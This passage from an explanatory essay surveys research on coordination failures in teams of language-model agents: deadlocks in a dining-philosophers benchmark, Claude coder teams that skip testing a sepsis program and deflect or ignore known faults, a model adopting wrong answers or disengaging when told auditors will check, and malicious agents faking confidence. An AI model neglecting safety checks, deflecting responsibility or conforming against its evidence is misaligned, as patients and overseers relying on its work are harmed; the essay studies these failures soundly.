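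The games in which Claude's philosophers took turns are closer to mutual deference. Claude deadlocked in 60% of them, while three of the five models never deadlocked when taking turns. Taking turns should make the problem easy, because each philosopher can see what its neighbours have just done. In the deadlocked games, about 36% of Claude's moves were to wait, compared with 11% of Gemini's moves in games without a deadlock. In the Claude games that ran out of time, the philosophers did almost nothing but wait or reach for forks they couldn't take, and none of them ever held two forks or put one down. Grok showed a milder version of the same pattern. Hasan and BusiReddyGari think that both models tend to wait by default in this setting. They expect that a prompt discouraging waiting would help, but they did not test one.

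### What ended the deadlocks

The first version of *DPBench* reported that letting the philosophers talk could make deadlock worse, and for GPT-5.2 it did. A philosopher sent each message along with its move, so its neighbours read "I will grab my left fork" only after it had moved. GPT-5.2's philosophers also did what they announced only 29% of the time. For the other four models, the changes in the table are small enough to be due to chance.

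The results differ in a later version, which adds tests where the philosophers discuss their plans for several rounds before anyone moves. Hasan and BusiReddyGari ran these tests, and most of the others in the next table, only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most often.

| Conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Deadlocks | Group meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 90% | 0.15 |
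| Instructions without the goal | 100% | 0 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 85% | 0.15 |
| Three rounds of discussion before each move | 0% | 0.56 |
| Advice to predict what the neighbours will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Advice to wait a turn or two sometimes | 0% | 0.28 |
| Even numbers take the right fork first, odd numbers the left | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% | 1.11 |

Telling the philosophers their shared goal made no clear difference, since 90% and 100% are too close to tell apart with so few games. Instructions on how to reach the goal nearly eliminated deadlock. With five philosophers, the rule based on even and odd numbers produced the most meals of any rule and needed no extra calls to the model. Three rounds of discussion also worked, but required four to five times as many calls.

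The advice to predict the neighbours is harder to interpret because the same paragraph included a suggestion to consider waiting if everyone was likely to grab at once, which hinted at the solution. The philosophers may therefore have needed more than just to think about each other.

Larger groups did better because this deadlock requires every philosopher to hold exactly one fork, which becomes less likely as the group grows. Llama's deadlock rate also fell, from 77% with five philosophers to 17% with ten. Larger groups don't have this advantage in the act-or-defer game, where identical agents find it harder to produce exactly one decider as their number grows.

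Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that deadlock comes from the protocol rather than the model, because the protocol is symmetric and makes all agents commit before anything distinguishes them. The Gemini results support this, though zero deadlocks in 20 games is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. But under the same protocol, different models deadlocked at rates from 25% to 90% when all agents chose at once and from 0% to 60% when they took turns, so the model matters too. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

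### Leaving a problem to the rest of the team

Psychologists have found that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others could help, and call this *diffusion of responsibility*. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues looked for this effect in teams of Anthropic's Claude models.

In their main task, the agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500, but a missed case is fatal. Their instructions are to catch at least 95% of cases and spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program can do both on the 100 test patients. Because 28 of them have sepsis, catching 95% of cases means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. The safety score is the percentage of sepsis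 cases that the program catches.

Sometimes one agent writes the whole program. In the team version, a project manager splits the work into eight parts and gives each to a different coder. All nine agents use the same model and share files, but the coders can't send each other messages. In a second task with the same structure, the agents build a program that recommends news articles, and they have to balance views against misinformation. The program's safety score is the percentage of recommended articles that are not misinformation.

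| Model | Team's shortfall on sepsis, in points | Team's shortfall on news, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, has the largest shortfall on sepsis and the smallest on news, so a reader who saw only the sepsis column might wrongly conclude that more capable models make worse teams. Testing one agent, or a team on one task, is therefore a poor way to predict how a team will do on another task.

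A lower safety score is not necessarily a mistake, because the lower-scoring programs also cost less. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the right balance between safety and cost because they consider it a well-informed decision by a model trained to behave well. This leaves the question of why nine copies of the same model would strike such a different balance.

To find out, the researchers had Sonnet 4.6 read the records of every run and note whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Sonnet also noted whether an agent that knew of the fault had *deflected*, by saying that somebody else should fix it, or *rationalised*, by arguing that nobody needed to. An agent that noticed the fault and did none of these things had ignored it.

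Teams of Mythos Preview tested the program less often than a single agent did, and noticed harm less often. When they noticed it, they were less likely to try to fix it. Agents in teams were also more likely to deflect, rationalise or ignore a fault. But averaged over the five models, an agent noticed harm in only 27% of the teams' sepsis runs. Much of the failure therefore seems to happen before any agent knows of a fault to pass on, because none of them has run the whole program.

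### Why naming one agent helped

Srinivasan and colleagues tried many changes to the teams. The next table gives the average gain in the sepsis score for some of them. The last column shows how much of the gain remains after adjusting statistically for whether anyone tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. If those three behaviours explained the whole gain, the remaining gain would be zero.

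| Change to the team | Gain, in points | Gain left after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| A group chat | 13 | 3 |
| A named safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| A written safety specification | 15 | 14 |
| Both the lead and the specification | 32 | 12 |
| One agent instead of a team | 24 | 4 |

The manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. Most of the resulting gain coincided with more testing and fixing. The manager wrote the specification before dividing up the work. The specification left the rates of testing and noticing harm unchanged, and seems to have worked by making each coder more cautious within its own part. This difference would explain why combining the lead and the specification was the most reliable approach. The combination brought the sepsis scores back into the single agent's range for all the models.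 On the news task, it came within a few points of the single agent for every model except Opus 4.6, which still fell 8 points short. The lead alone was less reliable, and with Opus 4.1 it produced no gain on sepsis.

The researchers assigned the changes at random, so the changes caused the gains. The adjustment is limited because they only observed the testing and fixing, which might partly reflect some other difference between the runs. On the news task, the same three behaviours accounted for just 16% of the gap between one agent and a team, and that could be chance.

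Srinivasan and colleagues tried several measures to close the gap, but none worked reliably. They tested three review arrangements, with and without instructions to look for safety problems: coders reviewed each other's work, each coder had a reviewer, or the manager reviewed everything. They also told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program and should fix any problem it saw. In the act-or-defer game, everyone should act if duplicated work does little harm, so this last instruction should have been enough. Each coder may still have expected another to run the tests, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

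Naming a lead also helped when teams of Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Without a lead, the teams' proposals scored worse on ethics than a single agent's. Adding an independent ethics lead with authority over the team raised the score above the single agent's. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that Naumov and Tao reached a similar conclusion in theory in 2025, using a definition of diffusion based on how many agents could each have prevented an outcome. All the models in the experiments come from Anthropic, where two of the researchers work, so the results may not hold for other companies' models.

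This is diffusion of responsibility within assigned roles, not circular delegation. The manager gave each coder a part of the program, and the coders kept to their parts. No agent handed a decision back to the agent it came from, and the teams did produce a program. In the charity example, Alice and Bob get the well dug, but testing the water is on neither's list of jobs.

### Expecting someone else to check

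An agent might also do less because it expects a reviewer to catch its errors. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) tested this with 22,500 runs on three models. The model has to find a reference number by following three linked facts through a long log. The prompt always includes a wrong number, presented as an unverified guess. In most runs, the prompt adds that a team of auditors, each a well-known AI model, will check the answer. If there are two or more, it also says they have already agreed on the wrong number.

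The table shows how often each model answered correctly when the background text came from a collection of software problems.

| Auditors mentioned | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One, with no stated view | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Two, who agree on the wrong number | 23% | 83% | 100% |
| Three, who agree | 30% | 95% | 100% |
| Five, who agree | 37% | 95% | 100% |

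Despite the title, this looks more like conformity than a bystander effect. If models were less careful because others would check, a single auditor should already lower accuracy, and five should lower it more than two. But a single auditor changed accuracy by at most 4 points in eight of the nine combinations of model and background text. GPT-5.4's accuracy collapsed when it was told that two auditors agreed, and fell somewhat less with larger panels, though the panels also differed in membership, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. GPT-5.4 still cited many of the relevant facts when it faced two auditors, which suggests that it often gave their answer despite having good evidence against it.

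The ninth combination is the exception. When the background text came from chat conversations, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98% to 25% at the mention of one auditor who had expressed no view. It adopted the wrong number only 7% of the time. Mostly it failed to give the right number, which Shehata and Li call disengaging from the task. Of all the combinations, this is the closest to a model leaving the work to a checker.

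The auditors exist only as a sentence in the prompt, so they can't defer to the model in return. The experiment therefore shows deference in one direction, and mostly deference of belief. A test of mutual deference would need a real reviewer that could also rely on the writer. The writer might then skip checking the answer because it expects the reviewer to do so, while the reviewer might approve the answer because it assumes the writer has checked it.

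### Polite loops and handoffs

An early example comes from CAMEL, a 2023 system in which Guohao Li and colleagues had two chatbots work on a task together, one as user and one as assistant. The pair sometimes kept thanking each other or saying goodbye without making progress. In some cases they recognised that they were in a loop but still didn't leave it. This is livelock, as in the corridor. The example is weak evidence about current models, which are very different from those of 2023, and a loop of goodbyes does little harm if the work is already done.

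Whether such a loop lasts depends partly on the software that runs the agents. Srinivasan and colleagues built a program that wakes an agent whenever it receives a task or a message, and ends the run when no agent has anything left to process. If two agents each wait for the other to speak, the run ends immediately. If they keep thanking each other, each message wakes its recipient, and the run can continue until it reaches a time limit.

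There seems to be no well-documented case of a deployed system that stalled because its agents kept passing the same decision to one another. That isn't good evidence that such loops are rare, because a time limit may end them or someone may restart the task, and people have little reason to publish a report in either case.

### Detecting a circle of waiting agents

Some systems check for circular waiting while they run. *SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to coordinate several agents in a video game. The model writes a list of actions for each agent in advance. The lists can include steps where an agent waits for another agent to reach a certain point in its own list, or for something to happen in the game, such as an enemy coming into view.

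Many times a second, the software draws a *wait graph*, with a dot for each agent and an arrow from Alice to Bob if Alice is waiting for Bob. If Bob is busy with something else, Alice may wait a while, but she isn't stuck. If Bob is waiting for Alice too, the arrows form a cycle, and neither can reach the step the other is waiting for. Anyone outside the cycle who is waiting for Alice or Bob is also stuck, much as Dan's and Erin's votes were when they delegated into a cycle. When the software finds a cycle, it asks the coordinator for a new plan.

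If each agent waits for at most one other, the software can search for a circle by starting at any agent and following the arrows until they run out or return to an agent it has already passed on that walk. It then starts again from an agent it hasn't visited. It never needs to follow the same arrow twice, so the search time grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

The full system completed 96% of tasks in the standard version of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup, and 86% in Honor of Kings, a battle game with five players on each side. But the published comparisons don't include a version without the cycle search, so they don't show how much the search contributed. You et al. also trained the coordinator to avoid plans that end in deadlock, which should leave fewer cycles to find.

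A wait graph would miss some forms of mutual deference. If Alice's list tells her to wait until Bob names a site, and Bob's tells him to wait until Alice does, the software would find the cycle. But if both lists just say "wait until there is a site", each agent is waiting for an event rather than for the other agent, so the graph has no arrows and both agents could wait forever. The graph would also miss the two people in the corridor, who never stop moving, and two chatbots that tell each other "you decide" in ordinary sentences. A time limit would catch all of these, though it could also interrupt agents that were slowly making progress.

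Finding a cycle doesn't determine who should break it. In *SyncPlan* the new plan comes from the coordinator, which is not one of the waiting agents. If Alice and Bob had the alarm but no coordinator, both would learn that they were deadlocked, and each could still leave it to the other to act.

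## Whether voting prevents the stall

Alice and Bob could vote on the site, but this helps little if they are the only voters. Suppose each has read a survey and independently picks the better site 80% of the time. They vote the same way 68% of the time and tie the other 32%. If they toss a coin to settle ties, they choose the better site 80% of the time, no better than if Alice decided alone. If they have no rule for ties, a tie leaves them stuck again. Voting becomes more useful when Carol joins.

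### A ballot that must produce a result

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol must each send the driller a ballot marked "north" or "south" by the deadline, and he drills at the site with more votes. An odd number of votes can't split evenly between two sites, so one site always wins. Nobody can leave the choice to someone else, because each ballot must name a site, and "north" means the same site whoever writes it.

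The vote also makes the group right more often than any one agent. If each is independently right 80% of the time, all three are right in 51.2% of cases and exactly two are right in another 38.4%, so the majority is right in 89.6%. A majority of five such voters would be right 94.2% of the time, and a majority of eleven 98.8%. Results of this kind are called Condorcet jury theorems, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote about majority voting in 1785.

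The table shows what happens when one or more of the conditions change. Where voters can abstain, each abstains 30% of the time, independently of the other voters and of how it would have voted itself.

| Rule | Better site | Worse site | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three voters, all must vote, majority wins | 89.6% | 10.4% | 0% |
| Four voters, all must vote | 81.9% | 2.7% | 15.4% |
| Three voters, who may abstain | 74.1% | 9.1% | 16.8% |
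| As above, but at least two must vote | 59.0% | 5.3% | 35.7% |
| As above, but all three must vote | 30.7% | 3.6% | 65.7% |
| Three voters, all must vote and must agree | 51.2% | 0.8% | 48.0% |
| Three voters, all must vote, three possible sites | 89.6% | 5.6% | 4.8% |

A quorum, the minimum number of people who must vote, is supposed to stop a few members from deciding for everyone. Here, with a quorum of two, the chance of no result more than doubles, and 80% of the blocked decisions would have been right.

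Requiring unanimity makes a well at the worse site very unlikely, but leaves the village with no well nearly half the time. The rule is worthwhile only if a well at the worse site would do more than four times as much harm as a well at the better site would do good.

In the last row, the two worse sites attract mistaken votes equally often, and there is no result when each site gets one vote. Votes among language models can tie in the same way. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) describes a ballot for models that have debated a question. The ballot lists the final answers of three agents, and each agent must reply with only the number of the best one. No agent can abstain, but if the three answers differ and each agent votes for its own, the vote is a three-way tie. Circular deference also produces a tie, with the first agent voting for the second's answer, the second for the third's and the third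 for the first's.

The group can deal with most of these failures by agreeing in advance what happens if neither site wins. If Alice, Bob and Carol may abstain but the driller tosses a coin whenever the votes are equal, they always get a well, and it is at the better site 82.5% of the time.

### Abstaining in favour of someone better informed

Abstaining delegates the decision to whoever votes, without naming a delegate. It can be the best choice even when voting takes no effort.

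*The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) gives an example in which some voters know which option is better and the others know only that one option is 90% likely to be better. Suppose Alice knows the right site, while Bob and Carol think it is 90% likely to be the northern one. A coin toss breaks ties. Alice always votes for the right site, so the result depends on how Bob and Carol vote.

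| Bob | Carol | Chance of the right site |
|---|---|---|
| Votes north | Votes north | 90% |
| Votes north | Abstains | 95% |
| Abstains | Abstains | 100% |
| Votes south | Votes north | 100% |
| Votes south | Votes south | 10% |

If Bob and Carol both vote north, the site they think is better, they outvote Alice in the 10% of cases where the south is better. If Carol votes north, Bob does best by voting south, even though he thinks the south is probably worse. His vote changes the result only when Alice and Carol disagree, and they disagree only when the south is better. But if Bob and Carol both follow this reasoning and vote south, they outvote Alice whenever the north is better. If they both abstain, they don't have to work out which of them should cancel the other's vote.

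Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove a general version for elections where the number of voters is uncertain and any voter might be informed. An uninformed voter who is indifferent between voting for either option strictly prefers to abstain. A single vote matters only if it makes or breaks a tie. The informed voters all support the right option, so the wrong option is more likely to be trailing by one vote. An extra vote is therefore more likely to change the result if it goes to the wrong option. Feddersen and Pesendorfer call this the swing voter's curse. Fey and Kim (2000) addressed an error in the paper in a comment with the same title, but the three-voter example is easy to check by hand.

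The theory may explain why people already at the polls leave part of the ballot blank. In the 1994 Illinois elections, 3,106,566 people voted for governor, but only 2,144,200 voted on an amendment to the state constitution. Fatigue probably wasn't the reason, because the amendment came first on the ballot. These figures fit the theory, but they don't prove that the people who skipped the amendment were deferring to better-informed voters, since some may not have cared about it.

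The usual proofs of the original jury theorem assume that everyone votes "sincerely", for the option their own information favours. In *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Austen-Smith and Banks present a model in which it is not rational for everyone to do this, even though everyone wants the better option to win.

McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation by Rational Agents*, shows that this does not undermine the theorem. His argument uses the fact, noted earlier, that the best combination of strategies in a common-payoff game is always an equilibrium. Sincere voting by everyone is one combination, so the best one does at least as well. Therefore, if sincere voting beats the judgment of any single member, some equilibrium does too. The result doesn't guarantee that voters will find that equilibrium,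 and an election can have several.

### Whether everyone can abstain

It can be rational to abstain in favour of better-informed voters, but Morton and Tyran (2008), in *Let the Experts Decide?*, show that everyone abstaining can't be an equilibrium when each voter's information is better than chance and a coin settles ties. If nobody else is voting, someone who is right 65% of the time can raise the group's accuracy from 50% to 65% by voting. For the same reason, two agents in the act-or-defer game can't both rationally defer if each knows that the other will.

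Everyone may still abstain if the voters don't know whether anyone is informed. *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, 2005) describes an experiment in which each of seven voters has an independent 25% chance of learning the right answer and otherwise learns nothing. If both answers are equally likely, the uninformed voters all abstain in equilibrium. But 13.3% of the time nobody is informed, so all seven defer to an informed voter who doesn't exist, and a coin toss decides.

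When no voter is informed, they all abstain and a coin flip decides. This does no harm if the two answers are equally likely, because an uninformed vote would be no more accurate than the coin. If one answer has a probability of 5/9, uninformed voters still abstain in equilibrium, so a group with no informed voters is right 1/2 of the time instead of 5/9. This lowers the group's overall accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points, a small loss compared with the benefit of not outvoting informed voters in other cases.

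Abstaining is safe when a coin toss decides an election in which nobody votes. Suppose instead that an election with no votes leaves the village without a well, while other ties still go to a coin toss. An uninformed voter who expects the other uninformed voters to abstain should now vote for the likelier answer. Her vote raises the chance of a right decision by 9.9 percentage points through cases where nobody else votes, and lowers it by 7.9 points through cases where she ties with a single informed voter. The risk of a stall therefore gives uninformed voters a reason not to all abstain.

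Battaglini and colleagues ran 240 elections with students at Princeton, in groups of seven. In each election, the roll of a die selected one of two jars. Each student picked a ball hidden on a computer screen, and a quarter of the balls showed which jar it was. The students then voted for a jar or abstained, and each received 80 cents if the group was right and 5 cents if it was wrong. In some elections, the computer added two or four votes for the first jar, regardless of which jar the die had selected.

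| Probability of the first jar | Votes added by computer | Uninformed students who abstained | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | None | 91% | 100% |
| 1/2 | Two | 51% | 64% |
| 1/2 | Four | 19% | 24% |
| 5/9 | None | 73% | 100% |
| 5/9 | Two | 63% | 67% |
| 5/9 | Four | 38% | 27% |

Most uninformed students who voted when the computer had added votes helped to cancel those votes by choosing the second jar, even when the first jar was more likely. This is good evidence that they were thinking about when their vote would matter, rather than abstaining because they felt ignorant. If the students chose independently, the 91% abstention rate implies that nobody voted in about 7% of the elections in that group, and the coin toss decided the result.

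Morton and Tyran tested small committees in which the voters knew who was better informed. They put 141 people in Copenhagen into groups of three, which stayed together through many rounds. Each person received a signal about which of two boxes contained a prize, and everyone knew how accurate each signal was. The groups made 2,820 decisions, and all three members abstained in only about five of them.

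These people often deferred when they shouldn't have. When the three members' signals were 83%, 79% and 79% accurate, the group would have been right 90% of the time with everyone voting and 83% with only the expert voting, but the less informed members abstained 42% of the time, and the expert decided alone in 30% of decisions. When the accuracies were 90%, 65% and 65%, the less informed members abstained 92% of the time, and there the group did best if only the expert voted. When all three had equally good signals, they abstained only 6–7% of the time. Knowing who the expert was made the less informed members defer too much, but the expert also knew to vote, so the deference was rarely mutual.

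More gradual differences in expertise don't seem to lead to general abstention either. McMurray (2009), in *Information and Voting*, analyses a large electorate whose members share an objective but have information of varying quality. The least informed abstain, but a substantial fraction of the electorate keeps voting no matter how many experts there are.

### Language models that vote to stop

Agents that vote once and count the ballots will get a result if they have a rule for ties. But a group that votes on whether its discussion is finished can stall. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested this second kind of voting with groups of 4, 8 or 16 language models that had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50.

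Each agent starts with a random number. In every round, it sends all the others a number and a short justification. After seeing the proposals, each agent votes to stop or continue. The game ends when at least two thirds vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all the agents then hold the same number and at least one of them started with it. The agents share the goal of agreeing, and none has a preference about which number they choose.

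In 600 runs without any malicious agents, the groups succeeded only 41.6% of the time.

| Condition | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, with a warning about malicious agents | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, without the warning | 75.4% |
| Groups of 4, both models | 46.6% |
| Groups of 16, both models | 33.3% |

Most failures were timeouts rather than agreement on an invalid number. The warning made agreement less likely even though every agent was honest. This fits the earlier argument that doubts about whether others share an objective do the most harm when a task needs everyone's cooperation. When Berdoz and colleagues added real malicious agents to groups of eight honest ones, the malicious agents also mostly caused timeouts.

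These are failures of repeated consensus, which requires much more than a single ballot. The agents must converge on a number, and enough of them must then recognise that they have converged. A timeout counts the same whether they never converged or converged without voting to stop. The prompt included an instruction to look at what most of the other agents were proposing and choose a number that would help, but no rule for choosing when no number was ahead. Two agents that each adopt the other's number will swap numbers forever, as Alice and Bob did with their notes.

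Every agent could see every proposal, so they could have agreed after one exchange by all adopting the lowest number from the first round. The experiment therefore shows that these models didn't reliably find or follow such a simple rule, not that the task was hard. Both models come from one family and are small, with roughly 8 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The larger one did much better, so the 41.6% is weak evidence of how the most capable current models would do.

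### Changing what the agents see

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) removed the vote to stop. Agents again had to agree on a number from 0 to 50, but the game ran for a fixed number of rounds, so it could end with the agents still holding different numbers. The agents were copies of an even smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, and each saw only the proposals from the round before.

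Anand and Pappas also tried a filter from classical research on networks with faulty members. Before an agent sees the latest proposals, the software sorts them and removes a fixed number of the highest and lowest. The agent then chooses its next number from what remains. The filter is meant to stop malicious agents from pulling the group towards extreme values, but it also helped when no agents were malicious.

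| Malicious agents, alongside 15 honest ones | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 100% |
| Two | 30% | 100% |
| Four | 20% | 100% |

In this test, the filter removed six numbers from each end whether or not there were six malicious agents. With only honest agents, this left two or three numbers near the middle, so all the agents saw nearly the same narrow range, and the filter had mostly determined the outcome before any model responded. Each figure comes from only ten trials, so the improvement without malicious agents could be partly luck. With malicious agents, the filter also helped greatly in the other tests where every agent saw every proposal. It added little in a network where agents saw only some of the proposals, because groups with up to four malicious agents usually agreed there without it. Giving unfiltered agents more rounds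 didn't reliably help.

Extreme numbers are easy to remove, but written answers have no obvious order from low to high. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026), each agent instead scores its neighbours' answers, discards a limited number that it scores below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. After a fixed number of rounds, each agent's current answer becomes final.

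They compared this with a method that weights answers by how confident each agent claims to be. Groups of seven solved maths problems. Four members used a stronger model, two used a weaker one, and one was malicious and always claimed complete confidence. Under confidence weighting, the stronger members' accuracy fell from about 80% before the exchange to between 41% and 50% afterwards. Under the new method, it stayed between 77% and 80%. Deferring to whoever claims the most confidence can therefore make accurate agents less accurate if those claims aren't verified. Both methods stop after a set number of rounds, so the comparison is about accuracy rather than stalling.

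### Voters who make the same mistakes

The jury theorem assumes that voters make mistakes independently, but copies of one model may make the same mistakes. Suppose again that Alice, Bob and Carol are each right 80% of the time, but that all three sometimes share a single opinion and otherwise form their opinions independently.

| | Always independent | Shared half the time | Always shared |
|---|---|---|---|
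| Majority is right, if all must vote | 89.6% | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| No result, if all must agree | 48.0% | 24.0% | 0% |
| No result, if each independently abstains 30% of the time | 16.8% | 9.8% | 2.7% |

If voters always share an opinion and all have to vote, they always reach a result, even under a unanimity rule. But three of them, or a thousand, are no more accurate than one. A group can therefore look decisive because its members repeat each other's errors, and its agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

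Similarity prevents a split vote, but similar voters can still stall if they may abstain. The bottom row assumes that voters decide independently whether to vote. If Alice, Bob and Carol are copies that abstain whenever they are unsure, and they are unsure about the same questions, they will abstain together. With an abstention rate of 30%, nobody votes in 30% of cases, compared with 2.7% when they abstain independently.

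Voting in sequence can also make opinions less independent. If Bob and Carol see Alice's ballot before they vote and both copy it, the result is only as accurate as Alice. Language models may do this, since GPT-5.4 often gave a wrong answer after its prompt claimed that two other models agreed on it. Secret ballots remove this source of correlation, but they don't help if voters have all learned the same mistake.

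### What a vote leaves open

A vote can settle which site to use, but Alice, Bob and Carol can still defer to each other on other decisions, such as who calls the vote. If any of them can call it, each might wait for another to do so. Calling a vote twice does little harm, so all three should be willing to call one, but a fixed date is safer because nobody has to act first. The experimenters opened every vote in the laboratory elections, so these studies don't show how often a group fails to hold one.

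Someone also has to list the options. If the list includes "wait for another survey", that option can win a valid vote and win again the next time. The language models that voted on whether to stop had this option in every round. A vote on who should choose the site can fail in a similar way. If Carol breaks the tie between Alice and Bob in Bob's favour, he can still hand the choice to Alice unless the rules forbid it.

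Someone then has to act on the result. If the driller counts the ballots himself and drills at the winning site, the vote leads directly to a well. If he waits for one of the voters to tell him the result, they face the act-or-defer game again, this time with three players. They may all know that the north won and each assume that another has told him, much as the coders in an AI team left it to others to test the finished program.

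Finally, voters may choose what they expect the others to choose instead of what they themselves think is best. This works well when any agreement will do, as in the game of choosing a number. It can also make sense under a unanimity rule. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol know before reading their surveys that the north is 60% likely to be better, and that choosing the wrong site is as bad as getting no well. If they vote as their surveys suggest, they agree on the better site only 51.2% of the time. If they ignore the surveys and all vote north, they get the better site 60% of the time. Under majority rule, ignoring the surveys would lower their chance of choosing the better site from 89.6% to 60%. None of them could fix this alone, because the other two votes for the north would still decide the result.
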